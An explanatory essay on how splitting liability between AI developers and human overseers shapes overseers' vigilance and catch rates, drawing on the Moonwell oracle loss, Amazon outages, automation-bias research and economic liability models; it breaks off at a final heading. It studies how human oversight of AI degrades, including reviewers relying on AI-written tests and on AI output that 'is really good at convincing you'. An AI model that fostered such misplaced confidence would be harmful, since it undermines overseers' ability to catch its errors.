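# How Splitting Responsibility Between Humans and AI Assistants Affects Human Vigilance

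## What it means to split responsibility, and what vigilance is

When a person works with an AI assistant, some errors get past both of them. A radiologist may overlook a tumour that the software also overlooked, or a programmer may approve faulty code that a language model helped write. Who answers for such an error depends on law, employers and custom, and may also affect how carefully the person checks the next piece of work. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have each studied parts of this effect. The overseer is the person who uses, monitors or approves the work of an AI system. The developer is the company that builds the system and can make it more reliable.

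It is imprecise to speak of splitting responsibility between a human and an AI, because the AI cannot owe anyone money. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons. Any share the overseer does not carry therefore falls on the developer, the overseer's employer or some other party, or it stays with the victim.

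### The Moonwell loss

Moonwell is a lending service that runs on public blockchains. Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay part of the debt and take collateral in exchange. Moonwell gets its prices from an oracle, a program that supplies market data. In February 2026 a contributor submitted a change to the oracle's settings, and the record of the change lists Claude Opus 4.6, a model built by Anthropic, as co-author. One new setting mispriced a token called cbETH, which trades for about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The setting should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether but left that step out, so the oracle priced the token at $1.12 when it was worth about $2,200. Borrowers lost 1,096 of the tokens, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, and Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million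 in bad debt.

The change had passed several checks, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous post on a site that covers cryptocurrency losses. Copilot, a second AI tool, reviewed the four changed files and left four comments, none about the missing multiplication. Human reviewers approved the change, and holders of Moonwell's governance tokens then voted 99.1% in favour. Automated tests existed, but none compared the new price with a plausible range.

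The post blames the AI for the error, but the contributions by Claude that it lists are small repairs and do not include the price formula. One was a test that prices are greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 passes. A person and an AI system worked on the faulty change together, and the published accounts do not establish which of them introduced the fault.

### Four things called responsibility

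Causation does little to settle who was responsible for the loss. Porter and colleagues, who build on a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The submission, the approval, the vote and the missing price test all plausibly qualify. Liability and moral blame normally require causation, but too many people meet that requirement for it to show how responsibility should be divided. Four narrower senses of responsibility are more useful for that.

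Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, so the party that pays is not always the one that erred. A party can also pay without being liable. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that Moonwell's team proposed to repay about 181 borrowers, with roughly $310,000 coming at once from a treasury and the remaining $2.37 million from future revenue over up to twelve months, if the token holders agreed. Those two sums cover the whole net loss, and neither the reviewers nor Anthropic would pay anything under the plan.

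Accountability is an obligation to somebody, usually an employer, a regulator or the public. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of it as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. A person can be accountable without any risk of having to pay, and without being to blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the person who must give reasons for what happened from the person who deserves resentment for it.

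Amazon had such a case in March 2026, when a senior vice president held a meeting about recent outages of its shopping site. Amazon said that in one outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The teams at such meetings have to explain the causes, which can be disputed, while the company absorbs the lost sales. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that a document for the meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

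A role carries duties before anything goes wrong. A code reviewer, for example, has to examine a change whether or not it turns out to be faulty. Porter and colleagues propose that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously is not achievable. Organisations can also assign duties badly. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, uses a list of such failures that includes duties nobody holds, duties two parties hold, and duties nobody has communicated. Moonwell may have had the first two failures at once. Several parties had the general job of checking the change, but the accounts do not identify anyone with the specific job of comparing the new price with the market. Mikko Ohtamaa, a software developer who examined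 the incident, said that someone should have checked the change manually before it went live, and that nobody did.

The last sense, psychological responsibility, is the overseer's own feeling that the outcome depends on them. Hart's classification has no separate place for it, and a court can find someone liable who never had the feeling. It matters because vigilance is something the overseer does, so a written rule can affect it only through the overseer's motives. A feeling of responsibility is one such motive, but not the only one. One reviewer might check carefully purely because a mistake would be expensive, and another might do so with nothing at stake. A reviewer who sees that Copilot has already commented, and knows that a vote comes next, might feel that much of the work lies with others, though there is no record of what Moonwell's reviewers felt.

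These senses can apply to different people in the same incident. At Moonwell, the reviewers had the duty to examine the code, but the proposal was for the project as a whole to pay. In hospitals, liability may instead fall on an individual. Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a potential "liability sink", who absorbs the legal consequences of a wrong AI recommendation even where the system was at fault, because the person nearest to the harm is often the easiest to sue.

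"Giving the overseer more responsibility" therefore doesn't fully describe a policy or an experiment. A court ruling that raises the damages a clinician must pay changes the clinician's liability but not their role. A researcher who tells volunteers that they will have to justify their answers changes their accountability, and perhaps their feelings, with no money involved. Applying evidence about one of these changes to another requires further argument.

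### Vigilance, confidence and the catch rate

Psychologists who study monitoring often use "vigilance" to mean sustained attention to rare and unpredictable events over long periods, as in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. A broader definition suits work with AI assistants, where an overseer may read a document at their own pace as well as watch a display. Here, vigilance means the effort and attention an overseer puts into finding errors. Researchers can observe it in, for example, how long a person spends on each item or how often they open the raw data behind a recommendation.

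The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer finds before harm is done:

catch rate = errors found before harm ÷ errors the AI made

Suppose an AI assistant writes 1,000 changes to a program, 20 of them faulty, and the reviewer finds 15 of the faults. The catch rate is 75%, and five faults get through. If a better model makes only four faulty changes in 1,000 and the reviewer, having relaxed, finds one, the catch rate drops to 25%, but only three faults get through. The catch rate can therefore fall even as overall harm falls. An overseer can also reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything, so the rate means little without a count of the good work rejected. Finally, a problem counts as caught only if it is found in time to prevent the harm. Moonwell's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and restricted new borrowing, but this does not count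 as a catch, because automated traders had already begun seizing collateral and correcting the price required a five-day vote and waiting period.

People who put more effort into checking don't necessarily find more errors. The fault at Moonwell was an omission from the code, so a reviewer who didn't know what unit the price feed used could have read every changed line carefully and still missed it. A glance at the resulting price would have exposed it. Measuring only how long people spend checking therefore doesn't show how many errors they would catch. If a study records only the errors caught, readers can't tell whether the people who missed them were careless or were looking in the wrong place.

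A third quantity is the overseer's confidence that the work is right. Clean formatting and sensible comments can raise it without fixing any errors. Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin said after the Moonwell loss that "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, distinguishes the overseer's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. Someone who trusts the system more than themselves has a reason to defer to it even when their own first judgement was correct.

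Organisations often keep records of approvals, such as a vote of 99.1% in favour, but these at best capture confidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) states that a record of a human accepting a piece of work does not establish that the work is correct.

### Complacency, bias and the errors they lead to

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, lists three elements that definitions generally share: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. For example, after testing Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, admitted in an email that he had missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls (quoted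 in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*).

That definition depends heavily on its norm. Checking a system rarely is not a failing if the system almost never errs and its errors do little harm. Roughly, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the loss it would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of checking. An overseer who would bear a tenth of the loss may sensibly check less than the victims would want, and an observer who counts the whole loss will call the same conduct complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that many studies avoid the norm by counting errors that people miss or detect slowly. This brings back the earlier difficulty that a person can check and still miss an error.

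Automation bias is using an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, or, in the wording that Sterz and colleagues quote, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution based on figures from a faulty accounting system that did not use AI. People accepted the figures even though that meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, observes that researchers had typically studied complacency and bias separately, and proposes a single model for both. The two overlap in practice, since a person who accepts the output without searching for other information has also failed to monitor it.

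The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a clinician misses a tumour because software marked the scan as normal and they stopped looking. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation, as the Amazon engineer did when acting on the outdated wiki advice.

Omission errors are hard to identify because they are defined by their cause. Moonwell's reviewers missed a fault that two AI tools had also missed, but this was an omission error only if the tools' failure to flag the fault discouraged the reviewers from looking for it. They might have missed it anyway. Commission errors are easier to isolate. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method, from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, in which researchers count the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's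 wrong answer. This order of events is artificial, and the method may understate the problem in ordinary work because people who have to commit to an answer first have already done some of the searching that automation bias would otherwise have led them to skip.

### Safety cases and two opposed expectations

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If an AI system errs once in a hundred tasks, an overseer who catches nine in ten errors reduces uncaught errors to one in a thousand tasks. Relying on that overseer in the safety case may be cheaper than making the system ten times more reliable. Baum and colleagues stress the difference between assigning oversight and carrying it out, and the calculation fails if the organisation has assigned the oversight but nobody really does it.

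There are two conflicting expectations about whether assigning people responsibility helps ensure that they do that checking. One is that more responsibility makes people more attentive, because someone who will face consequences for an error, or have to explain it, has a reason to look for it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who feel accountable may try harder to understand the situation and stay focused.

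The opposite expectation is that responsibility changes who is blamed but not how attentive people are. Blame comes after the harm, perhaps years later, and may concern a task that nobody could have performed well. Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of a wider system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Organisations have an interest in where that blame goes. When news reports linked an AI coding tool to a disruption of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, the company said the cause was a user's error in configuring access controls, according to GeekWire. That explanation may well be accurate, but attributing the fault to one person does not make the next person more attentive.

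Accountability might even lower the catch rate without affecting attention. Sterz and colleagues raise the case of overseers who must file a report whenever they override the system. If they expect to have no good explanation for an override, they may notice a doubtful output and still let it stand.

A direct test would give two groups of overseers the same AI system, the same errors and the same amount of time, but make only one group answerable for the result. If responsibility makes people more attentive, that group should check more and catch more errors. If responsibility only changes who gets blamed, observers will judge that group more harshly for the errors it misses, but it will check no more than the other group. The answerable group could also work harder and catch no more errors, because extra effort does not reveal errors of that kind.

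## How liability rules shape care when two parties can prevent an accident

Economists who study accidents focus mainly on legal liability, because they can express it as a sum of money and calculate how a person should respond to it. In their models, people take care only as far as it lowers what they expect to pay. Care, or precaution, means time, effort or money spent to make an accident less likely, such as an overseer's vigilance or a developer's work to make an AI system more reliable. Economists use the term bilateral precaution when two parties can each lower the risk of the same accident. Their usual example is a driver and a pedestrian, but the reasoning also applies to a developer and an overseer.

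### The standard model

The first formal economic model of accident law, according to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, came from Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. The economist Steven Shavell developed it further, notably in a 1987 book, and Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) contains a compact version. An injurer spends x on care and a victim spends y. An accident happens with probability p(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more, and it does harm worth h to the victim. The expected cost to both of them together is:

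total cost = x + y + p(x, y)h

The social optimum is the pair of spending levels, x* and y*, that minimizes this total. At that point, the last dollar either party spends on care lowers expected harm by exactly one dollar. Any further care would cost more than the harm it prevented, so some accidents still happen at the optimum.

A liability rule determines who pays for the harm. Under that rule, each party chooses the level of care that minimises its own costs, taking the other's care as fixed. The result is an equilibrium if neither party could lower its costs by changing only its own care. Economists call a rule efficient if it leads the parties to choose x* and y*.

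In this model, the developer can be the injurer and the overseer the victim. For example, a company that uses an AI system for its own accounts loses its own money when it misses an error. Often the victim is someone else, such as a patient, and the developer and overseer are both potential injurers. Lawyers call this a joint tort, and Golding's *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* studies it separately. The overseer decides how much care to take in a similar way in both situations, because the decision depends on their liability share, the fraction of the loss that they expect to pay.

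### A numerical example

Suppose an AI system errs in 5% of cases and each uncaught error does $10,000 of harm. Without checking, the expected harm is $500 a case. The overseer can choose any catch rate e from 0 to 1, at a cost of 500e² dollars a case. Each increase in the catch rate is more expensive than the last. Raising it from zero to 10% costs $5, while raising it from 90% to 100% costs $95.

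An overseer with liability share α expects to pay:

500e² + 500α(1 − e)

This is lowest where 1,000e = 500α, so the overseer chooses e = α/2. An overseer who bears the whole loss catches half the errors, spending $125 a case on checking and leaving $250 of expected harm, for a total of $375. That is the lowest possible total, so a 50% catch rate is optimal for this system even though errors get through in 2.5% of cases. An overseer who bears half the loss catches a quarter of the errors, and one who bears a tenth catches 5%.

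Now suppose the AI's error rate falls to 1%. Expected harm without checking drops to $100 a case, so a fully liable overseer reduces the catch rate from 50% to 10%. Uncaught errors still fall, from 2.5% of cases to 0.9%. The overseer is not being complacent, because 10% is the optimal catch rate at this error rate.

This works only if the overseer knows the error rate. An overseer who wrongly believes the 5% system errs only 1% of the time will also choose a catch rate of 10%, and errors will get through in 4.5% of cases. Making that person fully liable doesn't help, because they already are. The formula also assumes that more effort reliably finds more errors.

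### Care under each rule

Suppose first that the developer is the injurer, the overseer is the victim, and the law never makes the developer pay. The overseer bears the whole loss and chooses e = 0.5. The developer has no legal reason to spend anything on reliability, although it may have a commercial one. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the bad ones, so restaurants take care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene and has no reason to improve it. Similarly, a developer gains little from a more reliable system if buyers can't tell its error rate from a competitor's.

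Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The developer has good reason to reduce errors, but an overseer who receives full compensation has no reason to look for them, and e falls to zero. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because another party bears part of the cost and cannot see the effort. They call the bilateral version "double moral hazard", according to *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022).

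Courts can restore the overseer's incentive by allowing a defence of contributory negligence, under which the developer pays unless the overseer's care fell below a required standard. If the standard is e = 0.5, an overseer who meets it spends $125 on checking and bears no loss. Falling short would leave them with the whole loss and a total cost of at least $375, so they comply. The developer expects to pay for any remaining harm, so it has the right incentive too.

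Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if its own care fell below the required standard, so it meets the standard. The overseer then bears the loss from any remaining errors, and so again chooses e = 0.5. Both parties therefore take optimal care.

Comparative negligence divides the loss when both parties are negligent. In Feldman and Singh's *Comparative Vigilance* (2009), each party's share of the loss is its shortfall in spending on care divided by the sum of both shortfalls. If the developer underspent by $300 a case and the overseer by $100, the overseer would bear a quarter of the loss. If only one party is negligent, it bears the whole loss. An overseer who expects the developer to meet its standard therefore has a strong incentive to meet its own.

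Shavell credits Brown with proving that all the negligence rules, and strict liability with the contributory negligence defence, lead both parties to take optimal care if courts set the standards correctly. The proof assumes, for every rule, that each party expects the other to take optimal care. When the developer has been careless, the rules differ in their effect on the overseer. The following comparison shows this, with the AI's error rate held at 5% and the overseer's standard at 0.5. Whether a 5% error rate counts as careless depends on what the developer could reasonably have achieved.

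| Rule and situation | Loss the overseer bears | Catch rate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for the developer | All of it | 0.5 |
| Strict liability, no defence | None | 0 |
| Strict liability with contributory negligence | All if e is below 0.5, otherwise none | 0.5 |
| Negligence, careful developer | All of it | 0.5 |
| Negligence, careless developer | None | 0 |
| Negligence with contributory negligence, careless developer | All if e is below 0.5, otherwise none | 0.5 |
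| Comparative negligence, careless developer | A share α if e is below 0.5, otherwise none | 0.5 if α is above about 0.27, otherwise α/2 |

The figure of 0.27 comes from comparing two costs. Meeting the standard costs the overseer $125. An overseer who ignores it and expects to bear a share α will choose e = α/2, at a total cost of 500α − 125α², which is less than $125 when α is below 2 − √3, or about 27%. At that threshold, the catch rate drops from 50% to about 13%.

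Feldman and Singh prove that, in the standard model, two careless parties cannot each rely on the other's fault indefinitely. If both are careless, their combined spending and losses exceed the lowest possible total cost, which is more than both would spend on meeting their standards. At least one of them would therefore save money by complying. In the example, if the overseer expects to bear less than 27% of the loss, the developer is left with more than 73% and has a strong reason to improve the system. That reason may come too late if the system is already in use, and a contract that caps the developer's liability may remove it. Economists have since modeled the choices of an AI developer and its users more directly.

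### Comparative negligence when courts make mistakes

Comparative negligence is now the dominant rule in American tort cases (Edelman, 2007, *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*). If courts never erred, the older rule of contributory negligence would produce the same care, and economists would have little reason to prefer comparative negligence. Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen argued in 1986 that comparative negligence is better when courts cannot measure care accurately. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a party who only just meets the standard could bear the whole loss if the court makes a mistake, so it takes too much care to be safe. Dividing the loss makes such a mistake less expensive for that party and reduces the excess care.

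The numerical example illustrates both this argument and its weakness. Suppose the developer was negligent, the overseer's standard is 0.5, and the court's estimate of the overseer's catch rate may be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Under contributory negligence, the overseer raises the catch rate to 0.6, so that no such error can make it appear to fall below the standard. If comparative negligence would leave them with half the loss, they choose about 0.57, which is closer to the optimum. But if it would leave them with only 30%, they stop trying to meet the standard and choose 0.15.

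Bar-Gill (2001), in *Does Uncertainty Call for Comparative Negligence?*, rejected the claim that comparative negligence is generally superior when courts err. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence*, followed with numerical simulations in which other rules could do better. They also questioned Daniel Rubinfeld's 1987 argument that comparative negligence is superior to other negligence rules because of private information. Taking care is harder for some people than for others, and a court may be unable to tell who they are. Under comparative negligence, liability rises gradually as care falls, so people can choose the level of care that suits them instead of clustering at a single standard.

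*Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* later defended splitting the loss when the standard of care is too high. If a court demanded a catch rate of 0.8 from the example's overseer, they would comply under an all-or-nothing rule, because complying costs $320 and the alternative costs $375. Checking and remaining harm would then total $420 a case, well above the optimum. If the developer had also fallen short of its standard and the overseer expected to bear 70% of the loss, the overseer would choose a catch rate of 0.35, and the total would be about $386. Ignoring an excessive standard can thus be more efficient than meeting it, but if this overseer's share were below 40%, they would check so little that the total would exceed $420.

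The case for comparative negligence therefore depends heavily on the share of the loss that a careless overseer expects to bear, which may be hard to predict. Edelman shows that at least two ways for a jury to apportion fault can lead to radically different results. An overseer who doesn't know whether they will bear 20% or 60% of the loss after a lapse cannot tell whether their share will be above or below the 27% threshold.

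### Why sharing a loss weakens effort

Splitting every loss between developer and overseer in fixed proportions, without inquiring into fault, leaves at least one of them with too little incentive to take care. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) shows this for a team whose members can observe their total output but not each other's effort, and who divide the whole output among themselves. For a developer and an overseer, the output is the loss they avoid.

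*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves that dividing a team's output among its members cannot make all of them work efficiently. Efficiency requires each member to work until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the value it adds to the team's output. A member who receives only a fraction of that value will stop sooner. Everyone would work efficiently only if each received the full value of what they add, but the shares of a single output add up to one, so only one member can.

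That version assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, but the careful proof also covers more abrupt schemes, such as a bonus that disappears if output falls. Suppose output falls slightly. Any member could have caused the fall by slacking, and nobody can tell who did. To deter everyone, the team would have to cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient level of effort, that saving roughly equals the whole fall in output. A team of two would therefore have to cut total pay by about twice the fall in output, which it cannot do while still paying out everything it produces.

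In the numerical example, suppose the developer can cut the error rate from 5% to 1% by spending $200 a case. Total cost is then lowest, at $295 a case, when the developer spends the money and the overseer catches 10% of the remaining errors. No division of a single loss leads both to do this, because the overseer will catch that many errors only if they bear the entire loss, and the developer will pay for the improvement only if it bears a little over half.

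Holmstrom's result leaves open how much this matters. If the developer in the example bears the whole loss, the overseer stops checking, but the total cost is $300, only $5 above the minimum. If the overseer bears it, the developer leaves the error rate at 5% and the total is $375. Holding the developer liable is clearly better here, even though the overseer will not be vigilant. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) reports that a European Commission expert group recommended a similar approach in 2019, with losses falling on whoever can avoid or insure against them most cheaply. Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. It fits less well where the developer can remove some errors and only the overseer can catch the rest.

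One solution is to make the two parties' payments add up to more than the loss. Feldman and Singh mention a rule under which each party pays the full cost of the accident. In the example, the overseer then chooses e = 0.1 and the developer spends $200 to save $360, so both do what is efficient. The victim needs only one of the payments, and the state could keep the other as a fine. Inside a firm, Holmstrom gives this role to a principal, such as an owner, who can withhold money from the whole team when output is low.

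Team members' attitudes to risk also matter. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmstrom's solution works for people who care only about their average payoff, but not generally for people who dislike risk. When team members are risk-averse, punishing all but one of them after a bad result can sometimes bring about efficient effort without withholding money from the team, though few employers would want to manage code reviewers that way.

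### How a fault standard avoids the problem

Under a negligence rule, the parties' shares still add up to one, but both can have a full incentive to take care because liability depends on what each party did as well as on the size of the loss. Feldman and Singh describe how a party's share can jump from zero to 100% when its care falls just short of the standard. In the example, an overseer who lets the catch rate slip from 0.50 to 0.49 saves about $5 on checking but takes on $255 of expected liability. A developer can face the same kind of threat at the same time without the loss being divided between them, because neither pays for fault if both comply.

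Feldman and Singh construct a rule under which liability changes gradually with care, rather than jumping suddenly, and both parties still choose the optimal amount. They also examine a rule that rewards people for exceeding the standard, and find that its simplest form can lead both parties to take too much care. An employer who reduced an overseer's liability for every extra hour of checking might similarly pay for checks that cost more than they save.

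All these rules depend on someone observing how much care was taken, and Feldman and Singh assume that courts do this accurately. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can hardly establish this after a crash, so it cannot include it in the standard of care, and a driver who meets the standard has no legal reason to check. Much of an overseer's vigilance is equally hard to observe. A log may show that a radiologist had a scan open for four minutes, but not whether they searched it. If the court's standard is based on viewing time, the radiologist has a legal reason to keep the scan open long enough, but no further legal reason to look at it closely.

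Suppose a negligent overseer must pay the full $10,000, but only if the victim can prove the negligence. The overseer's incentive to take care then depends on how likely they think proof is. An overseer who thinks the chance is 20% faces the same expected payment as one who is certain to bear 20% of the loss. The threshold is therefore again about 27%, and below it the overseer does better by ignoring the standard. Some victims will not sue at all, because a victim whose legal costs would exceed the harm has no financial reason to bring a case. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

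AI also makes the standard harder to define. Craswell and Calfee observe in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that people often have only a rough idea of how a court will apply a word such as "reasonable". Buiten and colleagues see a particular difficulty with systems meant to improve on human judgement. If an overseer doesn't understand how the system reaches better decisions than they do, it is unclear whether they were negligent to rely on it, or when they should have overridden it.

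Under strict liability, nobody needs to observe the overseer's care. An overseer who pays for every uncaught error will choose e = 0.5 anyway, because inattention raises what they expect to pay. But the developer then bears none of the loss, and the developer's care may also be hard to observe. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI service to summarise medical records and cannot see whether it has passed the task to a cheaper model. Holmstrom's problem returns when both parties' efforts are hidden and they must divide a single loss.

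A fault standard also fails to control how much people use a risky system. In the example, suppose the harm falls on a third party and using the AI is worth $200 a case to the overseer. An overseer who meets the standard pays $125 for checking, gains $75, and ignores the remaining $250 of expected harm. They will keep using the system even though the checking and harm together cost more than the use is worth. Shavell makes the same point about motorists who drive carefully but too much, and proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can correct the amount of activity on both sides, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, as in Holmstrom's team.

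### Insurance, employers and limited means

Insurance can make the share of a loss that an overseer pays much smaller than the share a court assigns to them. Suppose the overseer is strictly liable but has insurance that covers 80% of any payment, at a premium that does not depend on how carefully they work. Their effective share is 20%, so they choose e = 0.1 and let errors through in 4.5% of cases. If the insurer could observe the catch rate and set the premium to match the expected payout, checking would lower the overseer's premium, and they would choose e = 0.5 again. Shavell concludes that liability insurance changes the incentive to take care without eliminating it. Where insurers cannot observe care, people generally do best to buy only partial cover, because keeping some of the risk gives them a reason to be careful.

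Under a perfectly accurate negligence rule, a careful overseer never has to pay, so they don't need insurance. If they have it anyway, it can weaken their incentive to meet the standard of care. With 80% cover, a negligent overseer bears only 20% of the loss, which is below the 27% threshold, so they would rather pay that than spend $125 on checking. Few people would buy such a policy at a price that reflected their carelessness. The risk is greater when someone else pays the premium or the insurer charges careful and careless people the same. Buiten and colleagues warn that mandatory insurance, which would protect small AI companies from bankruptcy, would also weaken the incentive to reduce harm.

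Banning liability insurance would not necessarily help. The former Soviet Union banned it, and some American jurisdictions still forbid cover for punitive damages, but Shavell finds no general case for such bans. People who dislike risk benefit from insuring against a ruinous payment. Even without insurance, lack of money can weaken the incentive to take care. An overseer who has only $2,000 to lose faces at most a fifth of a $10,000 loss, however much a court orders them to pay, and will check only as carefully as that smaller loss warrants.

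Most overseers are employees. If their employer promises to indemnify them, meaning to pay any damages on their behalf, their share of the liability falls to zero. If avoiding damages were their only incentive, their catch rate should also fall to zero. The employer bears the loss instead, so it has a reason to want errors caught. In the example, moving from no checking to the optimum lowers the total cost from $500 to $375 a case, so the employer could spend up to $125 a case on supervision without losing money.

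Unlike a court, an employer can examine the work before anything goes wrong. Suppose it inspects one case in ten and can tell whether the overseer actually checked it. A penalty worth $1,250 for each unchecked case it finds, such as a lost bonus or a worse chance of promotion, would make skipping the check as expensive as doing it. The penalty would apply whether or not the AI had made an error in that case. But if the employer can see only that the overseer clicked "approve", it has no advantage over a court.

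## Economic models of an AI developer and a human user

Who pays for an AI system's errors affects how accurate the developer makes it, and its accuracy affects how much an overseer checks. Changing the overseer's share of liability can therefore change checking both directly and by changing the system's accuracy. Several economists have modelled the developer's and overseer's choices together since 2019. They disagree about who should pay, mostly because they make different assumptions about what overseers, developers and courts can see.

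### An overseer who knows how accurate the AI is

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models an AI that gives advice and leaves the decision to a person, such as a doctor considering an intensive treatment for cancer. The AI predicts whether the patient has cancer and is right with probability q, which the developer chooses and pays for. The doctor separately tries to find out whether the patient would benefit from the treatment if they had cancer, and succeeds with probability e, which is the doctor's level of effort. Treating a patient who does not have cancer causes harm worth c.

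The doctor treats the patient if the AI predicts cancer, unless they have learned through effort that the treatment would be useless. If the AI wrongly reports cancer, this effort can prevent harm by leading the doctor to withhold the treatment. Like vigilance, it prevents harm only when the AI has made an error, but it is not quite the same as checking the AI, because the doctor never learns whether the prediction was wrong.

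Let v be the chance that the treatment would help a patient who has cancer. When the AI predicts cancer, the expected harm is:

(1 − q)[1 − (1 − v)e]c

An overseer with liability share α pays that fraction of the harm, plus the cost of their own effort, C(e). They do best to increase their effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it saves them:

α(1 − q)(1 − v)c = C′(e)

The left side is the saving in expected damages from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort, which rises as effort increases. A larger α increases the saving, so the overseer makes more effort. A larger q reduces the saving because there are fewer errors to guard against, so the overseer makes less effort.

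As in the standard model, an overseer who bears the whole loss chooses the right amount of effort. The developer also chooses the right accuracy, although it pays no damages. The developer in this model is a monopolist, and its customer knows how accurate the system is. A more accurate system lowers the damages the overseer expects to pay, so the overseer will pay more for it, and the developer collects the full value of the improvement through the price. Holmstrom's problem does not arise, because the developer's incentive comes from the price and not from a share of the loss. Full liability for an unbiased overseer is therefore optimal in this model.

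### An overseer who overrates the AI

Obidzinski and Oytana then suppose that the overseer believes the AI is right with probability q̃, higher than the true probability q. The condition for effort is the same, with q̃ in place of q. An overseer who bears the whole loss, but believes that a system with a 5% error rate errs only 2% of the time, makes as much effort as a well-informed overseer who bears 40% of the loss. Damages of two and a half times the harm would raise this effort to that of a well-informed overseer who bears the whole loss, but the model caps payments at the harm.

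The overseer's mistake also distorts how much the developer spends on accuracy. If a one-point improvement looks like two points to the overseer, the developer can charge for two and will spend too much. If it looks like half a point, the developer will spend too little.

Now suppose the law moves some of the liability to the developer. The direct effect is that the overseer has less to lose and makes less effort. Effort can rise overall only if the AI also becomes less accurate, which gives the overseer more errors to worry about. Starting from full overseer liability, the condition is:

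∂e/∂α + (dq/dα)(∂e/∂q) < 0

The first term is the direct effect of the liability share on effort, which is positive. The second is the indirect effect through accuracy. It is negative if the developer lowers q when α falls, and it has to outweigh the direct effect.

If the cost of effort is proportional to e², as in the previous section's example, effort is proportional to α(1 − q̃). Cutting the overseer's share from 100% to 90% then raises effort only if the error rate the overseer perceives rises by more than a ninth, for example from 2% to above 2.22%. Cutting the share from 100% to 50% raises effort only if the perceived error rate more than doubles.

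This is an odd argument for making developers liable, because the benefit to vigilance comes from the company making its product less accurate, whereas having to pay for a product's errors would normally lead a company to improve it. In the model, the developer might reduce accuracy for two reasons. First, it may have been overspending on accuracy because overseers overestimated every improvement, and it counts only the real improvement when weighing the part of the loss it now bears. Second, it knows that overseers relax when accuracy improves, and their relaxing now costs it money.

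Obidzinski and Oytana prove that developer liability will reduce accuracy if perceived accuracy rises faster than true accuracy. This condition is hard to meet when a system is already very accurate, because perceived accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It isn't met by a user who believes errors are half as common as they are, because that user sees each percentage point of real improvement as half a point. With such a user, developer liability could raise or lower accuracy. Extra effort by the user also doesn't guarantee less harm if the AI makes more errors. Some of the social gain in the model may be money saved on development.

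The result shows that full overseer liability is not always best when overseers are biased, but it would be hard to turn into a rule. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that the best share of liability depends on how large the bias is and how it changes with accuracy, both of which will vary between systems. They also note that overseers may have the opposite bias and underrate the AI. A fully liable overseer with that bias works too hard.

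### An overseer whose attention lapses

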